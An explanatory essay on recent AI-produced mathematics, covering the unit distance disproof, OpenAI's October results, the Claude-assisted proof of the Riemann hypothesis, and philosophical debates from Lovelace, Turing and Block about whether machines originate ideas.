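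The proof next uses these numbers to construct points in the plane. Numbers in a large field crowd together instead of forming a grid. For example, 7 − 5√2 is about −0.07, and other combinations are even closer to zero. However, every number also has companions, obtained by exchanging roots of the same equation. The companion of 7 − 5√2 is 7 + 5√2, which is about 14.07. The proof treats a number and its companions as the coordinates of one point in a space made of *f* planes, where the points form a regular lattice. It keeps the points whose coordinates all lie inside a disc of fixed size, then discards every coordinate except one. No two points land on the same spot. The quotients have length 1 in every coordinate, so two points that differ by a quotient land exactly one unit apart.

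Both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point now grow exponentially with *f*. With made-up figures of 1,000ᶠ points and 2ᶠ neighbours each, *f* = 10 gives 10³⁰ points with 1,024 neighbours each, and *f* = 20 gives 10⁶⁰ points with about a million each. In both cases, the number of pairs is roughly the number of points raised to the power 1.1. This exponent doesn't fall as *f* grows, because the primes don't get larger, so the number of pairs eventually exceeds the bound that Erdős conjectured.

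### What the towers supply

The argument requires fields of arbitrarily large degree in which the same primes always split. The number of classes must also grow slowly enough that dividing the combinations among them leaves enough in at least one class. In familiar sequences of fields, the number of classes can grow faster than the number of combinations.

Infinite class field towers solve both problems. A class field tower is a sequence of fields, each containing the one before, whose discriminants (a measure of how thinly a field's whole numbers are spread) grow at a fixed exponential rate. The discriminant limits the number of classes. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed that some of these towers never end. They described a tower's symmetries using generators (basic symmetries that produce all the others) and relations (equations the generators obey). If there are *d* generators and at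 most *d*²/4 relations, the tower is infinite.

Forcing a prime to split at every level adds relations, so the test also limits how many primes can be forced to split. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof with a tower built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The tower has five generators, so the limit is 25/4 = 6.25 relations. Forcing 101 to split at every level brings the number of relations to at most six, just under the limit.

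The model's own proof has a more delicate balance. It starts from ℓ auxiliary primes and can make a number of primes proportional to ℓ² split. The logarithm of the loss to classes, per unit of degree, grows only like ℓ log ℓ. Leaving out constants, ℓ² and ℓ log ℓ are 100 and about 23 when ℓ is 10, and a million and about 6,900 when ℓ is 1,000. For large enough ℓ, the gain from combinations therefore exceeds the loss to classes.

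### Which parts were new

Most of these parts had been in print for years. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had applied a similar argument about classes to another problem, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout a tower.

| Ingredient | Status | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Many grid steps of one length | Known | Erdős's 1946 construction |
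| Infinite class field towers | Known | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Primes that split all the way up a tower | Known | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| Sorting ideals into classes to produce numbers | Adapted | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed one number instead of exponentially many |
| High-dimensional lattices from towers | Adapted | Error-correcting codes and sphere packing, with no projection to the plane |
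| Raising the degree while the primes and the disc stay fixed | New for this problem | Sequences of fields in other combinatorial problems |

The last row is decisive. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper with the simplified proof, points out that Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, whereas the model fixed the primes and varied the field. Some number theorists routinely make that switch, but nobody had made it work for unit distances.

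The proof is therefore a recombination by the test used for human discoveries, since a number theorist could have stated every step in existing terms. Aschieri reaches a similar verdict in *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, and the Schneier on Security essay that denies models create concepts also relies on this proof. Aschieri contrasts it with Hannah Cairo's disproof of a conjecture in harmonic analysis, which he considers conceptually new and whose methods others then used widely. But reuse doesn't separate the two cases very well. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom and three others soon used techniques related to the model's to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

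### How the model found it

OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. An AI system wrote the prompt, which required a full proof or disproof, not partial progress. Automated graders judged the answer likely to be correct before any person studied it. OpenAI's paper includes the prompt and the model's final answer, a dense proof of a few pages.

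OpenAI released a summary of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, which runs to well over 30 pages, but did not publish the raw reasoning. The announcement also omits the number of problems in the collection and the number that the model failed to solve.

The summary begins with the grid and the formula 4 × 2ᵗ, then works through many ideas that fail. One takes *d* unit steps in different directions and marks every point that some combination of them reaches. This gives *n* = 2ᵈ points and about ½ *n* log₂ *n* pairs at unit distance, far fewer than Erdős's grid gives for large *n*. Other attempts use roots of unity, elliptic curves, finite fields and the rigidity of frameworks. The model's reasoning eventually reaches the observation that the coordinates of a best arrangement can always be solutions of polynomial equations, possibly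 of enormous degree, and the suggestion that the degree may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

Even number fields did not work immediately. One version seemed to give far more pairs than the grid, until the model found that a lattice can be so skewed that hardly any of its points fall in a small box. Shankar reports that most of the reasoning went into building a counterexample, and that the model moved quickly between ideas until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked through the proof methodically. This fits the account of combination as search and checking. However, Shankar may have been reading the same rewritten text, because a passage that Alon and colleagues quote from the reasoning appears word for word in the summary.

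A rewritten summary can show which approaches the model tried, but it is poor evidence of where an idea came from, because the rewriting may have dropped a remembered theorem or the title of a paper. The proof itself offers a small clue that the model was not copying a finished argument. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown that infinitely many primes can split in one tower, which would have made the comparison between ℓ² and ℓ log ℓ unnecessary, but the model used a weaker form of their method and made the comparison. It still clearly drew on the same body of theory.

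People improved the result almost immediately. The model had not calculated how far its exponent exceeds 1, and in the simplified proof the margin is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014. He allowed primes that split only partly, took high powers of small primes, and replaced a general bound on the number of classes with a sharper one from the literature. He also showed that this form of the argument can't raise the exponent past about 1.243, which is below the upper bound of 4/3. Others have continued the work. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a June paper on optimising such bounds, and Tao (2026) published *A digestion of unit distance constructions* in July.

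### Could an older model have done it?

The writer Erik Hoel made the main sceptical case in The Intrinsic Perspective. He accepts that the result is historic, but argues that it shows a step up in capability only if earlier models could not have produced it, and OpenAI's announcement included no control to test this. Soon afterwards the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same construction out of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on public sale. According to Hoel, who read the transcript, Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Hoel concludes that all we know for sure is that the internal model no longer needs to be told that a disproof exists. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that what matters is that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

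Hoel is right that we can't tell from the announcement alone how much better the new model was. But Ma's hint was very valuable, because most specialists believed the conjecture, and being told it was false would have redirected nearly everyone working on it.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another attempt, in which many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked through 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. The agents had no internet access, so they could not have looked up the proof during the run. But their operators knew that the problem had an answer, and a draft is weaker evidence than a proof that experts have checked. The two reproductions suggest that more than one strong model can find the combination once somebody directs it to this problem. They don't show whether either public model would have looked for a counterexample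 unprompted.

### How mathematicians judged it

OpenAI asked for the commentaries in the paper by Alon and colleagues, but they are not uniformly admiring. Gowers, who stresses that he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. But he had at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, which he expected to need a major new idea, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, although he doesn't claim that this happened.

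Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Without a hint of *k* bits, the expert could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the total work is roughly 2ᵏ plus the time needed to finish the proof. Ten bits mean 1,024 attempts, and thirty mean about a billion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's celebrated work on the related problem of distinct distances, but he calls this speculation. He also expects AI to soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

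A month earlier, Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. The solution surprised him, but less so once he heard it was a counterexample, and even less once he saw it was "a natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of the original grid. He thinks, with reservations, that it improves our understanding of discrete geometry, because it shows that number theory has more to offer the subject than people had suspected. But he notes that it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

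Daniel Litt, who checked the proof, calls it the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself, not just as a sign of things to come. He groups it with a few well-known problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and wonders how many more there are. Litt also notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far came from trying whole lists of problems, which is close to Hoel's suspicion that such successes may reflect how much attention a problem gets. Their main difference is that Hoel wants evidence that the models themselves have improved, while Litt is interested in what the neglected solutions reveal about how mathematicians work.

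### Why nobody had found it

Belief in the conjecture was clearly part of the reason. Erdős never wavered, and Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving him right. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. There was also evidence for the conjecture, because mathematicians had shown that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

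The relevant expertise was also divided between fields. Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, but few of them would have known the theory of class field towers. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood knew the relevant number theory, but neither had heard of the problem before OpenAI's proof. Wood believes that a group with the commentators' combined knowledge could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying OpenAI's, if someone had given them a reason to look. Nobody can test that now, and her hypothetical group would have started with Gowers's most valuable hint.

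Neither explanation applies to Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture with number fields. He considered families of fields with bounded degree. Letting the degree grow occurred to him, but he calls it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a great deal of time and often fails. Sawin explains that the easier approach, fixing a larger field and letting the grid grow as Erdős did, leaves the main term of the bound unchanged whichever field one picks. Someone who tried a few fields would reasonably have concluded that the choice made no difference. The improvement appears only when the degree grows and the size of the disc stays fixed, and to see it one has to get the sizes of the primes, the discriminants and the disc right together.

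## Whether AI has gone beyond known methods in mathematics

In August 2026 the mathematician Kasra Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued on Schneier on Security that AI results in mathematics were of two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove. Others, like the unit distance result, applied known techniques to problems where specialists didn't know the technique or hadn't thought of using it. Rafi and Schneier had not yet seen an AI system develop a substantial new conceptual framework, by which they meant finding the objects central to a question and building a theory that helps people understand them.

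The main counterexample Rafi and Schneier discuss is to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that move each point using polynomials, such as the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map changes a region's shape but not its area, and another polynomial map, from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map that scales areas (or volumes, in higher dimensions) by the same nonzero factor everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. An AI system found a map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map undoes. Checking it was quick, and Rafi and Schneier think the hard part was finding it among a large number of possibilities.

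Aschieri makes almost the same distinction, but between two kinds of intelligence, analytic and synthetic. Analytic intelligence works with concepts that already occur in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques. Synthetic intelligence creates concepts that are general and worthwhile in their own right, and he thinks only people have it so far. He used to call the two kinds mechanical and creative, but renamed them this summer because "mechanical" had begun to sound dismissive of systems that were solving decades-old problems.

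Aschieri's explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the problem it is given. A model that spent 10,000 steps on new definitions without solving anything would get no reward for them. This holds only if the definitions become useful after the attempt has ended, because training usually reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including any definitions. But theories often do become useful only later. Aschieri says mathematicians spent years on the abstract definitions of linear algebra before anyone used them on major problems. He also raises an objection to his own view. Doctoral students train on ordinary problems too, and they have their first deep insights only when they work on one question for a long time, so models that run for weeks or months might make the same transition. He expects to know by the end of 2027.

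### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers asked in his post of 12 August whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples, since most of their famous results up to then had been of that type. He doubted that the models had succeeded because the answers were counterexamples.

Whether a solution is a counterexample and whether it uses a new method are separate questions. The proof that *n*⁵ − *n* is always divisible by 30 covers every whole number, yet it uses only textbook facts. Conversely, Gowers describes a 1981 result by Gluskin, who needed pairs of *n*-dimensional convex shapes that no linear stretching could make nearly alike. Gluskin picked shapes at random instead of designing them, and showed that a random pair almost always works. His result is an example rather than a theorem about all shapes, but the idea was new and highly influential.

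In October, OpenAI released results from a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. The model fully or partly solved 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compared AI with people directly. He used zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts, then counted how many had been solved.

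| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

AI solutions look much like human ones, at least in form. Explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI solutions in the top 300 and about a quarter of the solutions that people found over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of each. At the historical rate of three or four a year, people would have solved only about 35 of these problems in a decade, so the difference in counterexamples could easily be due to chance.

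The ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, not how deep it is. A problem with a memorable name gets mentioned more often than an unnamed one, however fundamental the unnamed one is. But attention is the right measure for testing another of Rafi and Schneier's claims, that the early AI results were "relatively low-hanging fruit". If models mostly found solutions that nobody had looked for, they should do much worse on the problems that people have studied most. In Binder's figures they solved half of the top ten, a fifth of the next 20 and just under a third of the rest. This is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it, because specialists can study a question for decades and still neglect one direction, as they did with the unit distance problem.

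Neither count shows whether the methods were new. A model could prove hundreds of general theorems using only published techniques.

### Searching widely and choosing well

Gowers attributed the early successes to the fact that models could draw on a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. He noticed that a solution often amazed experts at first, but they then saw that a suitable specialist with the right small hint could have found it quite easily.

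Gowers thought models lacked a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere, which lets a mathematician abandon most of a huge search early. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its answers often ended by reducing his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five reductions there was no obvious progress. He suggested that models may have trouble acquiring a nose because published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains little about when to give up. There is also little pressure for a system to learn this if it can search easily.

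In their October figures, Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly one to 20 million tokens. Suppose a proof takes eight steps with ten options at each, giving 100 million possible paths. If trying one path takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough to try 20,000 paths, or one in 5,000. A model that solves such a problem within that limit must be choosing paths well rather than relying on volume alone.

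However, the model failed on about 3,600 problems, and the ones it solved may be those where the search had few branches. It would help to know which problems it failed on. If specialists expected most of those to need new theory, Rafi and Schneier would have a strong argument. The group theorist Henry Wilton, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complains that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems.

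### Old tools in new places

Experts have examined one of the October results, about the Riemann zeta function, especially closely. The function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. Its zeros, the values of *s* where it equals zero, determine how irregularly the primes are spread. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal ½. If the largest real part is *b*, the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number by roughly *x*ᵇ.

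Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that there are none to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. For the primes below 10⁸⁰, of which there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷, the new result limits the error in the predicted number to roughly 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the weaker result already implies most of what would follow from the full one.

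OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis surprised specialists. The number theorist Frank Calegari, in a digest that Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it "without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had also long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine this one didn't. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the proof uses tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł built for a different problem.

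Leech and colleagues report that the proof establishes a new sieve and that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Sieves go back to Eratosthenes, who found primes by crossing out multiples, and number theorists have devised many since. A new sieve is a new tool of a familiar type, so this result is best described as a recombination of known methods with some invention in how they are connected.

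It also exposes a difficulty with the claim about new frameworks. Only a problem that needs a new theory can test whether a solver can build one, and specialists were wrong to think this problem did. The absence of new concepts in the solution is therefore at least as much evidence about the problem as about the model.

Roman Sauer was surprised for a different reason. In the October release, he found his favourite trick in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he thinks "could not be farther apart". The trick, which comes from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over long periods), replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat close up, like the surface of a sphere) with an object made of many sheets. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on a form of curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work in another paper. Both papers also appeared in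 the solutions.

Sauer nevertheless calls the two solutions "deeply creative". He recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them, so he doesn't see reusing one as a sign that the solver lacks ideas. He is an excellent judge of where the trick came from, but he wrote this within two days of the release and had little time to study the rest of each proof.

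A third result replaced the approach specialists had been trying. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Whether an algorithm could do this for solutions in fractions remained open. For instance, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the whole-number solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5 and the fractional solution *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. Mathematicians had hoped to rule out an algorithm for fractions by finding a formula that defines the whole numbers inside the fractions, but nobody could find one. With such a formula, any algorithm for fractions would give an algorithm for whole numbers, which is impossible.

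OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages that there is no algorithm for fractions either, without defining the whole numbers. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same release, so it is part of a longer development rather than a single clever step. That is closer to the sustained work that Rafi and Schneier found missing, although the supporting theorems extend theories people had already built.

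An expert went further in crediting the model with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks where each link has a rule that fixes the colour of one end given the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, an algorithm can find one quickly by trying each colour at one point and following the links. But the conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

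Proving this requires converting problems already known to be hard into such networks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for years, thinks OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. Moshkovitz knows the earlier attempts well, so this opinion is better evidence of originality than an outsider's would be. But a construction can be new even if all its components are familiar, as the unit distance proof shows. It becomes a new theory only if people find that it explains other problems too.

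For most of the 372 problems, nobody has yet published a judgement like Dunn's or Moshkovitz's. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they have invited other mathematicians to help revise them. The well-documented cases mostly support the assembly claim. So does a remark by the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, that a key ingredient of the models' success is that they have taken in all past work in mathematics, which no person can do. But experts looked first at the most famous results, which may not be typical.

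### The Riemann hypothesis

The full Riemann hypothesis is a more demanding test because people had singled it out in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes this point in a comment reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. With earlier results, one could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Naming the problem beforehand removes that suspicion, but known methods could still get closer to the hypothesis than anyone had supposed, as had just happened with the weaker version.

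In August, a team at Anthropic asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that Claude soon gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question about the zeros. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalisation to a wider family of functions.

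The argument derives from a proof of an older analogue of the hypothesis, which André Weil established in general in the 1940s. The analogue concerns equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The number of solutions to this equation is always within 2√*p* of *p*. For *p* = 10,007, it is between 9,807 and 10,207.

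Around 1970 Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary way to prove such limits. In outline, he constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. The number of times a root is repeated is its multiplicity, so the root 1 of (*x* − 1)³ has multiplicity three. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a root of multiplicity M, there can be at most D/M solutions. A polynomial of degree 1,020,700 with multiplicity 100 at every solution would give the upper limit of 10,207. Stepanov's method uses a multiplicity of the order of √*p*, which is about 100 here.

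One checks multiplicity by taking derivatives. For example, (*x* − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at *x* = 1. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so, as Alpöge explains, it is hard to find anything like multiplicity in problems about ordinary primes.

He and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with exceptionally many symmetries, and number theorists use such functions to encode information about primes. A theta lift is an established way to convert an automorphic form with one set of symmetries into a form with another. In the new proof, the result of each lift goes into the next, and each lift stands in for one more degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should contain about √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X = 1,000,000. Alpöge expects this line to make mathematicians "fall out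 of their chairs", though he adds that it is hard to see what else the length could have been. Stepanov's multiplicity is also about a square root.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, explains how the proof uses the chain. The simplest sum in the proof adds up log *p* × (X/*n* − 1) over every prime power *n* up to X, where *n* is a power of the prime *p*. The total is close to X log X − 1.577X, which is about 12,238,295 for X = 1,000,000. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the actual total differs from this figure by less than 50. A zero off the centre line would eventually make the difference swing in both directions by much more than √X. Showing that totals of this kind don't get too high over certain long ranges of X is therefore enough to rule out such zeros. That upper limit comes from the theta lifts and other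 existing theories about the symmetries of equations. The rest of the argument uses well-understood analysis.

### Who contributed what

Alpöge describes his own part as guidance. He had been working with two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already "new and shocking", and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the hypothesis itself. After that, he says, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He says he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the later steps needed, so he probably did not supply those steps.

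Alpöge's choice of direction still matters, because choosing a direction is what Gowers means by "a nose." Most of the October results came from a single prompt. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) notes that Quanta Magazine's reporter contrasted them with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof is strong evidence that Claude could carry out and extend a very difficult plan, but weaker evidence that it would have chosen that plan.

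OpenAI's model was a third contributor. The October release included an argument about Siegel zeros, which are possible zeros of related functions very close to the edge of the strip. A stronger argument had made this one's conclusion redundant, but Alpöge recognised its method as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. His timeline runs from that argument on 6 October to 16 November, so one important piece of prior work was an AI result less than six weeks old. This makes it harder to equate "known methods" with methods that people invented.

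Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, suspects that Alpöge's success with AI reflects both skill and access to better models and more computing power, but he is unsure how much each contributed. He first compared the discovery to taking a book containing a proof off a shelf in an endless library. When a reader objected to the wording, he agreed that it suggested too little agency and added that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

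### What nobody understands yet

The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking all 175,187 files with Lean's own kernel and running a second, independently written checker on everything the theorems depend on. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code must contain a proof of every earlier theorem it uses.

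The proof evidently uses a great many published results. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres mentions, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao's first impression was similar. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof includes a census of the published results in the Lean code, and a literature audit would start from there. Such a census can show which theorems the proof borrowed, but finding out how much was invented requires understanding how the proof uses them, and that work is unfinished.

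Rubinstein wrote his 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. People can therefore see how the hypothesis would follow from those statements, but they don't yet have a readable account of the difficult middle of the argument. Alpöge generated a written version more than 250,000 pages long, which he calls a "travesty" and did not post. He also says he has not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

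On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Most of the original 17 million lines evidently didn't contain ideas, but the shorter code doesn't explain the proof either. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for Thorne's talk on the proof. Calegari concluded that "the work on RH can begin", and Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

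### What would count as a new theory

Gowers would accept that AI models had gone beyond known methods if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as a 2016 proof about the cap-set problem. The problem is based on the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a set if, for each feature, their values are all the same or all different. It asks how many cards can lie on the table without any three forming a set when each card has *n* features. For 1,000 features, the best upper limit before 2016 was slightly less than one in 1,000 of all possible cards. The limit that mathematicians proved that year is about one in 10³⁷, ignoring constant factors. Gowers had never considered anything like their method, and others quickly used it.

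Gowers's standard differs from Rafi and Schneier's. The cap-set method was a recombination, since it used polynomials and linear algebra in their existing senses. A model could therefore meet Gowers's standard with a brilliant use of old concepts, without building a theory.

A new theory would have to define something that specialists could not have described before without changing what their terms meant, and people would have to use it on problems other than the one it came from. Aschieri adds that a framework gives mathematicians questions as well as tools. AI systems have shown very little ability to come up with questions, since people posed all the famous problems discussed here. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to the October release, points out that working out what the good conjectures should be is also part of a mathematician's job.

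The zeta strip comes close to Gowers's standard, because it went far beyond every earlier result and experts did not expect it. But the people who know its methods best recognise them from earlier work. Given Moshkovitz's judgement, the Unique Games proof is a better candidate for new mathematics, and its case will be stronger if the construction proves useful elsewhere.

The most likely candidate for a new concept is the substitute for multiplicity in the Riemann proof. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method are both old. If the chain of lifts only happens to produce the right inequality for this problem, the proof is an enormous recombination of known methods. If it gives whole numbers something that behaves like multiplicity in general, number theorists have a new idea, although part of the credit would belong to Alpöge. Shorter proofs should help settle this. If they don't need the chain,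 it was probably just a way to reach the first proof. If they still use it and people begin to apply it to other problems, Rafi and Schneier's claim will no longer be true.

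## Whether it matters how an answer is produced

Even if number theorists adopt the chain of theta lifts as a new idea, some critics will deny that Claude thought of it. They object to how a machine gets its answers, whatever the answers are. People made this objection long before language models existed.

### Lovelace's objection

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was a nineteenth-century design for a programmable mechanical computer. Ada Lovelace wrote in a memoir about the engine that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950) answered her in the paper that introduced the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

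Turing thought the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to believe that the engine could originate anything. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that originates things, if such a machine is possible. He answered the claim that a machine can "never do anything really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not just grow out of what they were taught, or come from applying familiar principles.

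Turing preferred a testable version of Lovelace's objection, that machines never take us by surprise, and replied that they often surprised him. People expect otherwise, he argued, because they assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who believes this will see no merit in merely working out consequences. The insight claim depends on a similar assumption. The unit distance problem is a good counterexample, because Erdős's grid and infinite class field towers had both been in print for decades before anyone saw what followed from them.

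Lovelace's remark is no longer true if she meant that a machine can carry out only procedures that somebody already knows. OpenAI could order its model to settle the conjecture, but nobody there knew which steps would do it. If she meant that people build the machine and give it orders, the remark is still true, but it doesn't show that people worked out the steps.

### A machine that looks up its replies

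In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass a Turing test without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

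Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. The process need not be the human one. Martians with very different mental mechanisms could be as intelligent as we are, and only certain processes, such as this lookup, rule intelligence out. One objection is that, by this reasoning, any machine would display only its programmers' intelligence. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do, however much their parents contributed. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that very conversation.

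The pun suggests testing an AI proof by asking whether anyone had already thought of that answer to that question. When a model reproduces a proof from a 1977 paper, someone had already thought of it. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was new, although people had already thought of most of its parts.

Block also imagines a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly but contributes nothing, because a grandmaster has already chosen every move for the exact position on the board. A player who used ideas from a hundred old games to win a new one would still have to judge which ideas suited the position. Block's argument is therefore a strong objection to counting recall as intelligence, but a much weaker objection to counting recombination.

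### What the size of the table rules out

One objection is that nobody could build such a table. Block himself estimated that an hour's test would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which a single imaginable exception can refute. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this but asks what passing the test would show about a machine that could exist in our universe.

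English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. At that rate, there are 2²⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁵², plausible texts of 2,500 characters (about 500 words). A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even at one bit per entry, a table of that size could cover all plausible texts only up to a length of about 44 characters, or nine words.

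More storage hardly helps, because doubling it extends the conversation by only one character. Shieber puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is enough for about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), a later paper, also accounts for the time it takes to fetch a reply from storage, since no signal travels faster than light. That reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could converse for less than six seconds.

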